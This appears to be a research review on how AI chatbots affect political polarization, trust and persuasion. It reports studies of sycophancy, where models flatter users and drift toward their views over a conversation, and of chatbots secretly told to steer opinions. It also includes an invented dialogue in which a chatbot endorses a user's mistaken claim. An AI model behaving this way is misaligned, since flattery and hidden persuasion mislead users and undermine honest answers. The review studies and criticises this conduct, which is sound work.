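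The students spent slightly more than half of their reading time on text that opposed their own view, 54% with the search engine and 52% with the debate, and the difference was not significant. These percentages make the debate look somewhat more balanced than it was, because they adjust for the number of characters on each side and leave out sessions in which a student looked at only one side. Users who can choose the characters can avoid the ones they dislike, and these students chose on average about one fewer opposing character than agreeing ones.

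With both systems, people's opinions moved slightly from where they had started, and the difference between the systems was again not significant. The study can't show that balance caused the movement, because nobody used a one-sided system or read something irrelevant for comparison. On a five-point scale, people near the ends also have more room to move inward than outward. Shi and colleagues report that the debate helped people with a strong tendency to seek confirmation, but that result did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

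Balance can also mean supplying the viewpoints a particular group lacks. When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they tend to become more extreme, partly because they mostly hear arguments for one side. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues tested two AI participants in online discussions of Dutch climate policy. One compared the conversation with profiles built from a survey of over 12,000 people, picked a viewpoint nobody had voiced, and argued for it with evidence. The other summarised the discussion and looked for common ground.

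Fewer people moved further in their group's original direction with an AI that added missing viewpoints than with one that sought common ground. They mostly stayed where they were, and were no more likely to move against the group. The AI that sought common ground seemed to strengthen the group's initial leaning, which makes sense because the views shared within a one-sided group tend to favor that side. The study tested balance, although each AI message argued for a single view. It included only 16 students in four groups, and every group had some kind of AI, so the results do little more than justify a larger study.

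### AI systems that argue people toward the middle

Much stronger claims about depolarization come from experiments in which researchers told a chatbot to change people's minds. The success of deliberate persuasion doesn't show that a balanced answer would also reduce polarization.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) asked 811 Americans how far the United States should support Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). The experiment left out people who chose the midpoint, 4. The rest could talk for six minutes to one of two versions of GPT-4o. Walter told one version to persuade them to choose 4, and gave it fact-checked arguments for moving there from either side.

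Most people kept their original opinion, but those who talked to the persuasive chatbot ended, on average, 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the control group. The gap between liberals and conservatives in the persuasion group fell from 1.86 to 1.58 points, or 15%, while the control group's gap did not change. About a month later, Walter contacted the participants again under a different name, with a survey designed to look unrelated. Seventy per cent took part, and the effect was still significant.

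The control chatbot was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinion. Some of the 0.39-point difference may therefore come from reassuring the control group, and a comparison with an even-handed chatbot might have given a smaller difference.

In Walter's second experiment, on immigration, one group talked to the persuasive chatbot, another talked to a person whom Walter paid for success, and a third read the arguments available to the persuaders, five in favour of immigration and five for limiting it. That list is close to a multi-perspective answer. Its readers moved toward the midpoint, and the three formats did not differ significantly. This is the most direct evidence that an even list can moderate opinions, but it is weak. Walter had again excluded people who chose the midpoint, so regression to the mean could account for some of the movement, and the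 experiment had no untreated group for comparison.

A chatbot can also bring people with different opinions closer together by arguing against whoever it is talking to. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, assigned 527 Americans to argue either for their own view or, as devil's advocate, for the opposite one. Most of them argued with GPT-5.1, which took the other side in either a combative or a cooperative style, and 58 wrote an essay alone. People who argued their own side moved further toward the opposing view than the devil's advocates did (d = 0.20), and the difference between their ratings of their own camp and the other one shrank more (d = 0.21). The researchers had expected playing devil's advocate to open people's minds more, as it had in classroom debates.

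The likely reason is that people who argued their own side had to read a fluent case against it, while the devil's advocates read a fluent case for what they already believed. The AI argued one side and the user argued the other, so the experiment did not test a balanced answer or an instruction to moderate. The result suggests that reading opposing arguments mattered more than imagining them. A sycophantic chatbot, which would give each camp more of its own arguments, might have the opposite effect.

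### Closer opinions and unchanged feelings

If disagreement caused dislike, bringing people's opinions closer together should make them warmer toward their opponents. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, with two experiments on 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, one about immigration and the other about teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's position, so this too was deliberate persuasion. It used a generic message, a message tailored to the person, a six-turn conversation, or an interview that drew out the person's own reasons for changing their mind.

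Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the only clear exception was the interview on immigration. Respect for people on the other side rose significantly only in the two interactive formats on the schools question. Argyle and colleagues point out that the chatbot often argued for tolerance there as part of its case, so the extra respect may have come from that argument rather than from the shift in opinion. Their earlier work found that AI help with the tone of a conversation could increase respect without changing anyone's position.

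Walter's results are similar. In the Ukraine experiment, people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot felt no warmer toward their opponents than the control group did, and were no more likely to think that they shared the same moral values, but they did say they could understand an opposing view better. In the immigration experiment, people who read the list of arguments reported understanding their opponents less well than before, so a balanced list does not necessarily promote sympathy. When participants could share a dollar with someone from the other side, they gave between 20 and 25 cents on average, regardless of format.

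The dialogues in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues reduced dislike at first. When 350 of the participants returned two weeks later to discuss a new issue, the benefit had not carried over to their attitudes toward people on the other side of that issue. The researchers didn't ask again about the original issue, so the improvement may have lasted there. People who had argued their own side with the AI also supported democratic norms less afterwards than those who had written an essay for their own side (d = 0.35). That comparison includes few essay writers, and 44% of participants started with the highest possible score, so scores had more room to fall than to rise.

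A narrower gap between readers' opinions is poor evidence that an answer has made them more tolerant, so a developer who wants to know whether it has must ask readers about tolerance.

### Whether an answer should aim for less polarization

The argument for trying to reduce polarization is that it makes compromise harder, and everyone benefits from a democracy that can make decisions. Walter thinks tools that reduce polarization contribute to a public good, and notes that the midpoint was the most popular answer on Ukraine before the experiment excluded the people who chose it. But Walter also concedes that "consensus disappears once a specific position is chosen", which applies to the midpoint of a survey scale too.

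On Ukraine, the midpoint was to keep the current level of support, so the chatbot was arguing for whatever the government was already doing. If the government had doubled its aid the week before, the same instructions would have made the chatbot defend the doubled amount. A different set of options would also have moved the midpoint. The midpoint is even harder to justify on a factual question, because someone who is 50% sure that vaccines cause autism is badly wrong.

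Good information can also widen the gap. Two people might rate ranked-choice voting at 50 because they have never thought about it. They then read an answer whose verdict depends on whether the reader values a wider choice of candidates or a simple ballot. The one who cares about choice moves to 70, and the one who cares about simplicity moves to 30. The spread has gone from 0 to 20 and the gap from 0 to 40, even though the answer has done what it should. A model trained to minimise polarization would learn to leave such readers at 50, perhaps by being vague.

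Secretly instructing a chatbot to move users toward the centre also raises a problem of consent. Someone who asks about Ukraine wants to know about Ukraine, and the hidden instruction is an agenda, even if it is well meant. OpenAI's 2025 rules barred its models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda. For users who ask for help seeing the other side, however, an AI opponent of the kind Zhu and colleagues tested could be a useful exercise.

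Reducing dislike is easier to defend as an aim, at least when the dislike comes from misunderstanding what opponents believe. An answer can correct the misunderstanding by giving each side's reasons as its members would, without asking anyone to change their opinion. Some dislike is better founded, and a model shouldn't make a cruel position sound kinder than it is.

The measures are still useful for finding faults in an answer. If the gap between readers widens after they read it, a developer should find out which beliefs moved. If supporters and opponents now disagree more about a checkable fact, such as how many ballots drop out of the count, they probably read something unclear or something they had different reasons to distrust. If they agree about the number of ballots but disagree more about whether it matters, the developer can leave the answer alone.

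## Checking what the format does to trust

If an answer about ranked-choice voting presents the opponents' case fairly, a reader may decide the chatbot is honest and then ask it about her pension. Whether that is good for her depends on how accurate the chatbot is about pensions.

"Trust" can mean several things here. A user might believe this particular answer, for example that some ballots drop out of the count. She might trust the chatbot in general and expect its next answer to be right whatever the subject. Or she might have warranted trust, relying on the chatbot where it is usually right and checking it where it often isn't. Only warranted trust is clearly good for her, because believing an answer helps only if the answer is true, and general trust helps only if the chatbot is reliable on whatever she asks next. Most trust ratings can't distinguish warranted trust from general trust.

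### A balanced chatbot that conspiracy believers liked

People who believe in conspiracy theories tend to distrust mainstream news, which makes it hard for a source that presents both sides to win their trust. Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, built a chatbot called Infobot that offered eight news articles about climate change. Four took the mainstream view. The researchers called the other four alternative; two alleged a secret plot and two opposed climate alarmism. Participants scrolled through the headlines, which appeared in random order, read at least four summaries of their choice, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 on statements such as "I believe that this chatbot is trustworthy."

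| | Strong conspiracy beliefs | Weak conspiracy beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (177 people): trust | 5.48 | 4.39 |
| Study 1: intention to use such a chatbot | 5.86 | 4.05 |
| Study 2 (58 people): trust | 5.54 | 4.54 |
| Study 2: intention to use such a chatbot | 6.09 | 4.91 |

The first study sorted people by their belief in conspiracies in general, and the second by their belief in conspiracies about climate change. Dubey and colleagues originally expected believers to trust the chatbot less.

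In the first study, believers clicked on mainstream headlines about as often as the other group did, but spent less time on three of the four mainstream summaries. They spent an average of 21 seconds on one of them, compared with 36 for the other group. They may have liked being offered both sides more than they liked reading both, or they may simply have read faster. They also spent less time on one of the alternative summaries, and they were much younger, with about a tenth of them over 55, compared with nearly half of the other group. The two groups agreed about equally that human activity had caused global warming, so the believers may not have disliked the mainstream view. The second study recruited people who did reject that view, but a malfunction prevented the researchers from comparing the groups' reading times.

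A more serious limitation is that no participants used a one-sided chatbot for comparison. Conspiracy believers might rate any news source other than a newspaper highly, and perhaps rate a chatbot that offered only alternative articles even higher. The instructions also told participants beforehand that such chatbots present "a balanced selection of news items", so the ratings may partly reflect that description. Dubey and colleagues excluded people who read fewer than four summaries, some of whom probably disliked the chatbot, and didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. Infobot chose from a fixed set of articles, so the result may not apply to a model that writes its own answers.

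Even if the chatbot earned trust through balance, the balance was false, and that trust doesn't show that its answers were accurate. In *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers* (Dolan, 2026), Dubey similarly warned that the feature that made the chatbot appealing could "end up legitimising misinformation" if developers applied it carelessly.

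### How readers rate an answer when they don't know who wrote it

To measure how an answer's wording affects trust, researchers have to hide the model's name, because readers may already have an opinion of ChatGPT or Grok. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) did this in the Model Slant project, described in *Measuring perceived slant*. They collected 180,126 ratings from 10,007 Americans, who compared pairs of answers by 24 models on 30 political topics. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared these ratings with coverage. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) confirms that the answers were anonymous.

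Readers, including many Democrats, thought nearly all the models leaned left. Westwood and colleagues then told the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers were more ambivalent, readers saw less slant in them, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people also trusted the neutral answers more and thought they were better. One of these answers, from a Google model, included strong arguments for and against the death penalty and a statement that American states remain divided over it.

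In a later round of ratings, which Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher for quality than answers that favoured either party. This is weaker evidence than the test of the neutrality instruction, because the unslanted answers may have been better in other ways too. But it suggests that people don't simply prefer answers that match their own views.

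The ratings also bear on hostile media perception, the tendency of people with strong views on opposite sides to see the same news coverage as biased against them. Democrats often saw the same leftward lean in the models as Republicans did, but thought it was smaller. If hostile media perception had dominated, they would have thought the models leaned right. So people's politics seem to influence how much slant they see more than which way they think it goes. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) summarises a separate Washington Post test that also suggests some of the slant is real. In that test, ChatGPT gave left-leaning arguments most often, and Gemini gave arguments from both sides.

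Seeming unbiased doesn't guarantee trust, though. *Can AI become Walter Cronkite* (2025) reports an experiment on news stories in which readers thought AI journalists were less biased than human ones but trusted the human journalists more. So a developer who asks users only whether an answer was biased may misjudge how much they will rely on it.

Westwood and colleagues mostly chose topics that depend on values, so a neutral tone didn't conflict with a correct answer the way it does on other questions. Hall recalls that in February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide. Hall also told Harrison that readers might see bias in a model that just states the facts. If they do, a model trained to seem neutral would learn to hedge on settled questions, and its trust ratings could rise as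 its answers got worse.

### What happens when readers hear that the model is biased

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, kept the model and its instructions the same and changed only what people had heard about the model. They recruited 2,144 Americans who believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, for example, that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one such claim for three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which the researchers had told to argue for the economists' consensus without fabricating evidence.

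Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank waiting screen. Another quarter read a general notice that no AI system is perfectly neutral and that companies try to reduce bias. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The fourth group read a similar warning, along with facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true facts about Altman but chose different ones for each party. Republicans read about donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about a $1 million donation to President Trump's inaugural fund.

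| What people saw first | Average fall in agreement with the false claim (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.20 | |
| General notice | 1.17 | 2% (probably chance) |
| Warning about the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| Warning with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had firmly believed the claim, 34% of those shown a blank screen completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those shown the warning. People who read the warning also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, so they weren't just ignoring it, but nearly three quarters of the persuasive effect remained.

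The strongest warning lowered people's general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and their willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions by 0.20. Its effect on belief in the false claim was 0.22. A company that measured only general trust would therefore have seen an effect less than half as large as the effect on belief.

Since the model had the same instructions in every group, the differences must have started with what people thought of it. A model that people don't suspect of bias against them is more persuasive than the same model with a partisan reputation. In this experiment the warning made people less accurate, because the model was arguing for the expert view. A slanted model with a reputation for neutrality would presumably have the same advantage.

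People also seem to have accepted the warnings whether or not they matched the evidence. Readers in the Model Slant project had rated OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning. Yet Democrats who were warned that ChatGPT leaned right resisted the chatbot about as much as Republicans who were warned that it leaned left, as far as the sample could show.

This experiment damaged the model's reputation but didn't test whether improving that reputation would make the model more persuasive. Most people who saw the blank screen had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's bias to begin with. The claim that a multi-perspective format makes a model more persuasive later is therefore an inference from two sets of results. The Model Slant results suggest that balanced answers make a model seem neutral, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's suggest that a model persuades more when people don't think it is biased, but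 neither team tested both steps together. If both hold, a chatbot that has given someone many balanced answers will be unusually persuasive when it later recommends something. That would be useful when it is correcting a myth about vaccines but harmful when it is wrong or promoting a sponsor's product.

### Whether people trust it because it is a machine

Chatbots might also be persuasive because people think machines are more objective than humans, a mental shortcut that psychologists call the machine heuristic. If so, the same arguments should be less persuasive when people think they come from a person.

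*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI's arguments change people's beliefs by a different amount when people are told it is an expert. The 955 participants each held a conspiracy belief or another belief that experts reject, and GPT-4o argued against it for two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy beliefs and 5 points for the others, and the label made no significant difference. In the expert group, 45% clearly thought their partner was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

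A newer experiment found a difference, but the opposite of the one the machine heuristic predicts. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited 554 people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, each of whom believed a conspiracy theory. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 debated the theory with them, labelled either as an AI or as a human, such as a journalist or a communication student. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points with the AI label and 13 with the human label. The researchers had predicted that the AI label would work better.

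Some of that gap may exist because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and who were perhaps the most sceptical participants. If the excluded people had reacted like the AI-label group, the gap would have been about 4 points instead of 6. The two experiments also differed in topic and date. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may have become warier of AI, particularly about health.

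Neither result supports the idea that AI debunking works because people trust machines. Boissin and colleagues credit the facts and evidence in the messages. Perceived neutrality may still matter. Ballot's participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and those who rated their partner as more neutral changed their minds more. But they gave those ratings after the debate, so being persuaded may have improved their opinion of their partner. DiGiuseppe and Robison's result is stronger evidence that neutrality matters because they randomly assigned the warnings.

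Developers therefore can't rely on labelling an answer as AI-written to make readers more cautious or more trusting. The label is still worth including for honesty's sake.

### Measuring whether trust has outrun accuracy

There are already signs that people's trust doesn't follow accuracy closely. Users in the debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were bad at noticing false claims. Jillian Fisher, who led a study of politically biased chatbots, said in PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* that people of either party tended to mirror the model's bias after a few interactions. The Hoover Institution describes a similar result among people who didn't know that the model might be slanted, although those who were more interested in language models or knew more about them seemed harder to sway. Chen, Deng and Ahmed (2026), in *Trust in ChatGPT for political information consumption*,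 found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, but a survey of trust can't show whether they learned from experience that it is reliable or use it often because they already trusted it.

To measure warranted trust, researchers need answers whose accuracy they already know. They could show participants some correct answers and some with planted errors, and have them decide whether to rely on each one or look it up. A small bonus for good decisions would make the choice more realistic, and the researchers should correct the errors for participants afterwards.

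The table below uses invented figures for three versions of an assistant. A mistake means relying on a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one.

| Version | Correct answers people rely on | Wrong answers people rely on | Mistakes per 100 where the model is right 80% of the time | Mistakes per 100 where it is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 70% | 50% | 34 | 42 |
| A format that raises trust in everything | 85% | 65% | 25 | 45 |
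| A format that helps people spot errors | 80% | 35% | 23 | 29 |

The format that raises trust in every answer helps on the topic where the model is usually right and does harm on the topic where it is usually wrong. The format that helps people spot errors reduces mistakes on both topics. But a company that tracked only how often people relied on its answers would prefer the first format, because on the topic where the model is usually right, people would rely on 81% of its answers with that format and 71% with the second.

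An easier check is to ask users how many of the model's next 20 answers on a topic they expect to be right. If they expect 18 and the model gets 14, they trust it too much on that topic. The test should cover several topics, because someone who has seen good answers about voting systems may expect equally good ones about pensions. Researchers should also compare formats that contain exactly the same facts. If the multi-perspective version raises the estimate from 15 to 18 while the true score stays at 14, the format has increased trust without giving people more reason for it. Researchers can also track how often people open sources. If they open fewer after the format changes but need them just as much, they probably trust the model more than its accuracy justifies.

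These tests need human participants, because AI models are poor substitutes for them. Hall reports that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of real readers. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports that AI rewrites made news more acceptable across party lines, but that the models overestimated how well their changes would work.

If trust is too high, a standard warning that the AI can make mistakes may not fix it. The general notice in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had no detectable effect on how far people changed their minds, although it was about bias rather than mistakes, and the model was mostly arguing for something true. A specific statement, such as "This turnout figure comes from one small survey", is more promising because readers can see from it which claim to check. Researchers could test such statements with the same planted errors.

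## Keeping the follow-up conversation balanced

A chatbot conversation about ranked-choice voting can start with a balanced answer and become one-sided in later turns because the user asks about only one side, the model agrees with whatever she says, or the model draws on details it has stored about her. Each reply may look reasonable by itself, so a developer who grades answers one at a time can miss the problem.

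### A conversation that drifts

In an invented example, a user asks, "Should our city adopt ranked-choice voting?" The chatbot replies, "Ranked-choice voting makes it safer to back a minor candidate, but the ballot takes longer to fill in. The choice depends on which matters more to you."

She asks, "What are the main problems with it?" The chatbot answers, "Ballots take longer to fill in, and a ballot stops counting once every candidate ranked on it has been eliminated. The system can also eliminate a candidate whom most voters prefer to each of the others."

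Then she writes, "That's what I thought. My grandmother struggled with that ballot in the next city, and throwing out people's votes is just wrong." The conversation loses its balance in the chatbot's third reply: "You're right to be concerned. A system that throws out votes is hard to defend, and it hurts older voters like your grandmother the most."

When she asks, "So should I vote no?", the chatbot says, "Given what you've told me, voting no makes sense."

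The list of problems was one-sided, but the user had asked for problems and the ones she got were accurate. In the third reply, the chatbot accepts her claim that the system throws out votes, although it has just explained when a ballot drops out of the count. It also turns one grandmother's difficulty into a claim about older voters in general, and takes the user's side on a question of values. The apparently conditional verdict in the last reply depends on worries that the chatbot has just strengthened.

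### Questions about one side

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains that accurate answers to one-sided questions can mislead even someone who reasons well. Updating a belief by Bayes' rule works when the examples are a fair sample, but not when a chatbot picks them because they fit the belief.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that ranked-choice voting raises turnout. If it does, 70% of studies would find a rise, and if it doesn't, 40% would. She asks for studies that found a rise, and the chatbot describes three. If she treats them as a random sample, she multiplies her odds by (0.7/0.4)³ ≈ 5.4, and her estimate goes from 50% to 84%. But she asked only for studies that found a rise, and the chatbot could probably have found three whether or not ranked-choice voting raises turnout, so her estimate should hardly have changed. If the chatbot had told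 her that only four of the ten existing studies found a rise, her estimate would have fallen to about 13% by the same arithmetic.

The paper tests this by having people try to work out a rule for sequences of numbers. An ordinary GPT chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm the user's guess, and the confidence of the ordinary chatbot's 105 users rose by an average of 5.4 points. The same remedy applies to political questions, although they are very different from number rules. The chatbot can answer the question and explain how it chose the examples, as in, "You asked for studies that found a rise, but six of the ten I know of didn't find one."

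### Giving ground to the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or challenge, can build up over a conversation. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 150,000 simulated conversations with open-weight (downloadable) models. Another model played a user who defended a position for five turns. The tested models endorsed the user's argument in 40% of first replies and 68% of fifth replies when the position was progressive, and in 7% and 27% when it was conservative.

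The models therefore made concessions to both sides but still favoured one. They were also about 14 percentage points more likely to endorse a left-leaning user than a right-leaning one who defended the same position for different reasons. This gap almost disappeared in two of the models when Elbouanani and colleagues trained them further on political articles from Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia.

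The models would probably agree less with real users, because the simulated users were told to keep arguing their case. When the arguments came from a real debating site, the models agreed with 39% of left-wing users and 16% of right-wing users by the end of the conversation.

Jiang, Guo and colleagues, in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured how much real people and a chatbot each changed their positions during a conversation. They gave each of 266 Americans one of 50 controversial topics. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued against the participant's view for at least ten minutes, except in the control group, which read an opposing statement and could search the web. In a personalized version, GPT-4o also received the participant's demographic details, general opinions and initial argument.

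| Group | Average change in people's ratings (5-point scale) | Average change in the model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing statement | 0.75 | |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The models mostly moved from opposing the user to a near-neutral position. In 89 of the 166 conversations, the gap between user and model narrowed mainly because the model moved, and in 36 mainly because the user did. Emotional appeals worked well on the model, which changed its stance after 40% of them. For example, when one participant called the sale of location data "dystopian", the model agreed that it could feel intrusive. Personal stories, such as one about a grandmother, were also effective.

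Users noticed only part of this. With the standard chatbot, the gap closed by about 44% of the scale's length, but users perceived about 29%.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalization amplified the movement on both sides, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the model moved at all. The two chatbots differed by 0.29 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages, of −0.05 to 0.62. The small effect on people is also hard to interpret. Neither chatbot group differed significantly from the control group, but the control group had read an opposing argument too. The researchers also measured only the size of each change, not its direction, so someone who moved away from the chatbot's position counted the same as someone it persuaded.

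### A model with no assigned stance

A model can agree with nearly everyone and still move their views in the same direction. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied spoken conversations with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far. The 616 UK participants rated their view from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far) before and after. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk with a model that had no stance, talk with a model told to maintain one of the two positions, or record their views without talking to an AI. The conversations lasted about ten minutes, and none of the models had instructions to persuade.

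| Model's assigned stance | Movement compared with the control group | Conversations rated sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 toward "not far enough" | 98% |
| Not far enough | 0.96 toward "not far enough" | 87% |
| Too far | 0.38 toward "too far" | 87% |

On a 0–100 scale, the model with no stance moved people by 3.7 points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 6.5). That is less than half the 8.3 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured for models told to be as persuasive as possible, though on other topics. People who thought feminism had gone too far moved further than those who didn't. A model that only echoed its users would have produced the opposite pattern.

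Frantzi and colleagues didn't ask the model with no assigned stance to present both sides, so its conversations may not have been balanced. It brought up new evidence or examples in 73% of them, and it could easily have drawn more of these from one side. When a model was assigned a stance, how well it engaged with users depended on the position. The model told to argue that feminism had gone too far addressed the reasons of only 24% of the users who disagreed, while the model told to argue the opposite addressed the reasons of 83%.

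Gemini 2.5 Pro classified a conversation as sycophantic if GPT-4o reinforced the user's opinion or softened its disagreement so much that the opinion went unchallenged. This broad definition helps explain how almost every conversation could qualify even though opinions still shifted, because a model can praise a user's insight and then give evidence against their opinion.

Sycophancy had no detectable relation to opinion change, but the experiment was unlikely to detect one. If the three groups were about the same size, only around 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy. The confidence interval for its effect runs from about −0.5 to 0.4 points, which includes an effect as large as that of the model with no stance. Users of a sycophantic model did, however, think it agreed with them more, enjoy talking to it more and find it more persuasive.

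The direction of the shift may be specific to this topic. Good arguments that feminism has gone too far may be scarcer than arguments on the other side, and some people may hesitate to express that view. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, and a current model discussing voting systems could lean the other way or not at all. The effect also may not have lasted, since the researchers took the second rating right after the conversation.

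### What the chatbot remembers

A chatbot with a memory can lean toward a user's views before she has said anything in the new conversation. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes agreeing with users from framing an issue through their worldview. Memory profiles were associated with more agreement, and contexts that revealed more about the user led to answers that reflected more of her worldview. But memory profiles didn't increase agreement in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because it was bad at building them, and GPT-5.1 didn't become more sycophantic when it had more context about the user. *MemBubble* (2026) reports that memory also makes a model's answers to open-ended requests less diverse.

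Most such tests send questions to a model through a programming interface, where it has no stored memory of a real user. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, instead used people's own accounts just before the 2026 US midterm elections. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same election questions from each account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not told the memory setting, then rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to 3 (favours the Republicans).

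Sending every question twice was important because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the question is the same. It let the researchers subtract that ordinary variation from the difference between the two settings.

With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under 0.1 points on the judges' scale. If we pick one answer with memory and one without at random, the one with memory will favour the user's side more about 53 times in 100. The effect is small and the analysis is preliminary. But because answers move in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, the effect can disappear from an average across users.

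The slant would also be hard for a user to spot. Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate, and CITP found no substantial difference in sources or tone. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized. Some of that emphasis may be ordinary helpfulness. Someone who often asks about grocery bills may get more about the cost of living, and the answer will then favor whichever party looks better on that issue. The user still gets a less complete picture of the race.

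The audit may understate how much information about a user changes ChatGPT's answers, because the model often has access to her name and general location even with memory off. The audit also used prepared questions instead of the follow-ups people would have chosen, and it measured the answers, not their effect on anyone's vote.

### Why users may reward the drift

If people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, a developer who trains one on their ratings will make it agree more. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" version was told to put accuracy first and keep its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it.

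All four versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test, but they differed when a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. The objective version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

In a separate experiment, 200 people discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, while the ordinary version averaged 4.26 and 4.41. Participants also thought the objective version was less respectful than the others. The sycophantic versions did not get significantly better ratings than the ordinary version, which already agreed with users most of the time.

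People changed their ratings of the policies in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version they used. But their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% with the ordinary model.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so their results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. Their instructions also changed the model's manner along with its willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked only the manner. Someone who describes her grandmother's trouble with a ballot might accept a correction if the chatbot responded to the story first. An experiment could test this by varying warmth and agreement separately.

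### Why changing fewer minds is not a failure

Balance during a conversation need not reduce trust, according to a small experiment by Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*. In the experiment, 83 students talked with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an old model, about whether economic growth helps protect the environment. In every round, a balanced chatbot gave one argument for the student's point and one against it. An opposing chatbot always disagreed, and a reinforcing one always agreed.

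| Chatbot | Students who changed their stance | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 31% (9 of 29) | 5.49 |
| Opposing | 59% (16 of 27) | 4.56 |
| Reinforcing | 33% (9 of 27) | 5.17 |

The only significant difference in opinion change was between the opposing and balanced chatbots, and with groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 to 53 percentage points. Moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change. Every group used a chatbot, and a third of the students changed their stance even after a chatbot agreed with everything they said, so some of the changes in every group would probably have happened anyway.

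The opposing chatbot looks best only if every change of mind counts as an improvement. It argued against whatever each student believed, and the supporters and opponents can't all have been wrong. Suppose ten people support a claim, ten reject it, and the evidence favours the supporters. If a chatbot persuades six people on each side to switch sides, it changes 12 minds, but the number of people who are right stays at ten. If it instead sets out the evidence and persuades three opponents, it changes only three minds, but 13 people are now right. On a question of values, a reader who hears the other side fairly and keeps her opinion may still have got what she needed.

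The opposing chatbot also had to switch sides whenever a student did. One student thought it unreliable because it "changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once".

The style of a conversation with a chatbot may carry over to later conversations with people. Afterwards, the students debated the same topic with a research assistant who followed a script. Those who had used the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of exchanges, compared with 39% for the balanced chatbot and 31% for the opposing one. The balanced group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

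### Whether the results conflict

In the same conversation, a chatbot can change a person's views, as the experiment on feminism seems to show, and the person can change the chatbot's answers, as the one by Jiang and colleagues seems to show. The effect sizes are also compatible. On a 0–100 scale, the standard chatbot in the study by Jiang and colleagues changed people's ratings by about 3 points more than the opposing statement did (confidence interval about −5 to 12). That range includes most of the effects that Frantzi and colleagues found, so that smaller study may have missed an effect of that size.

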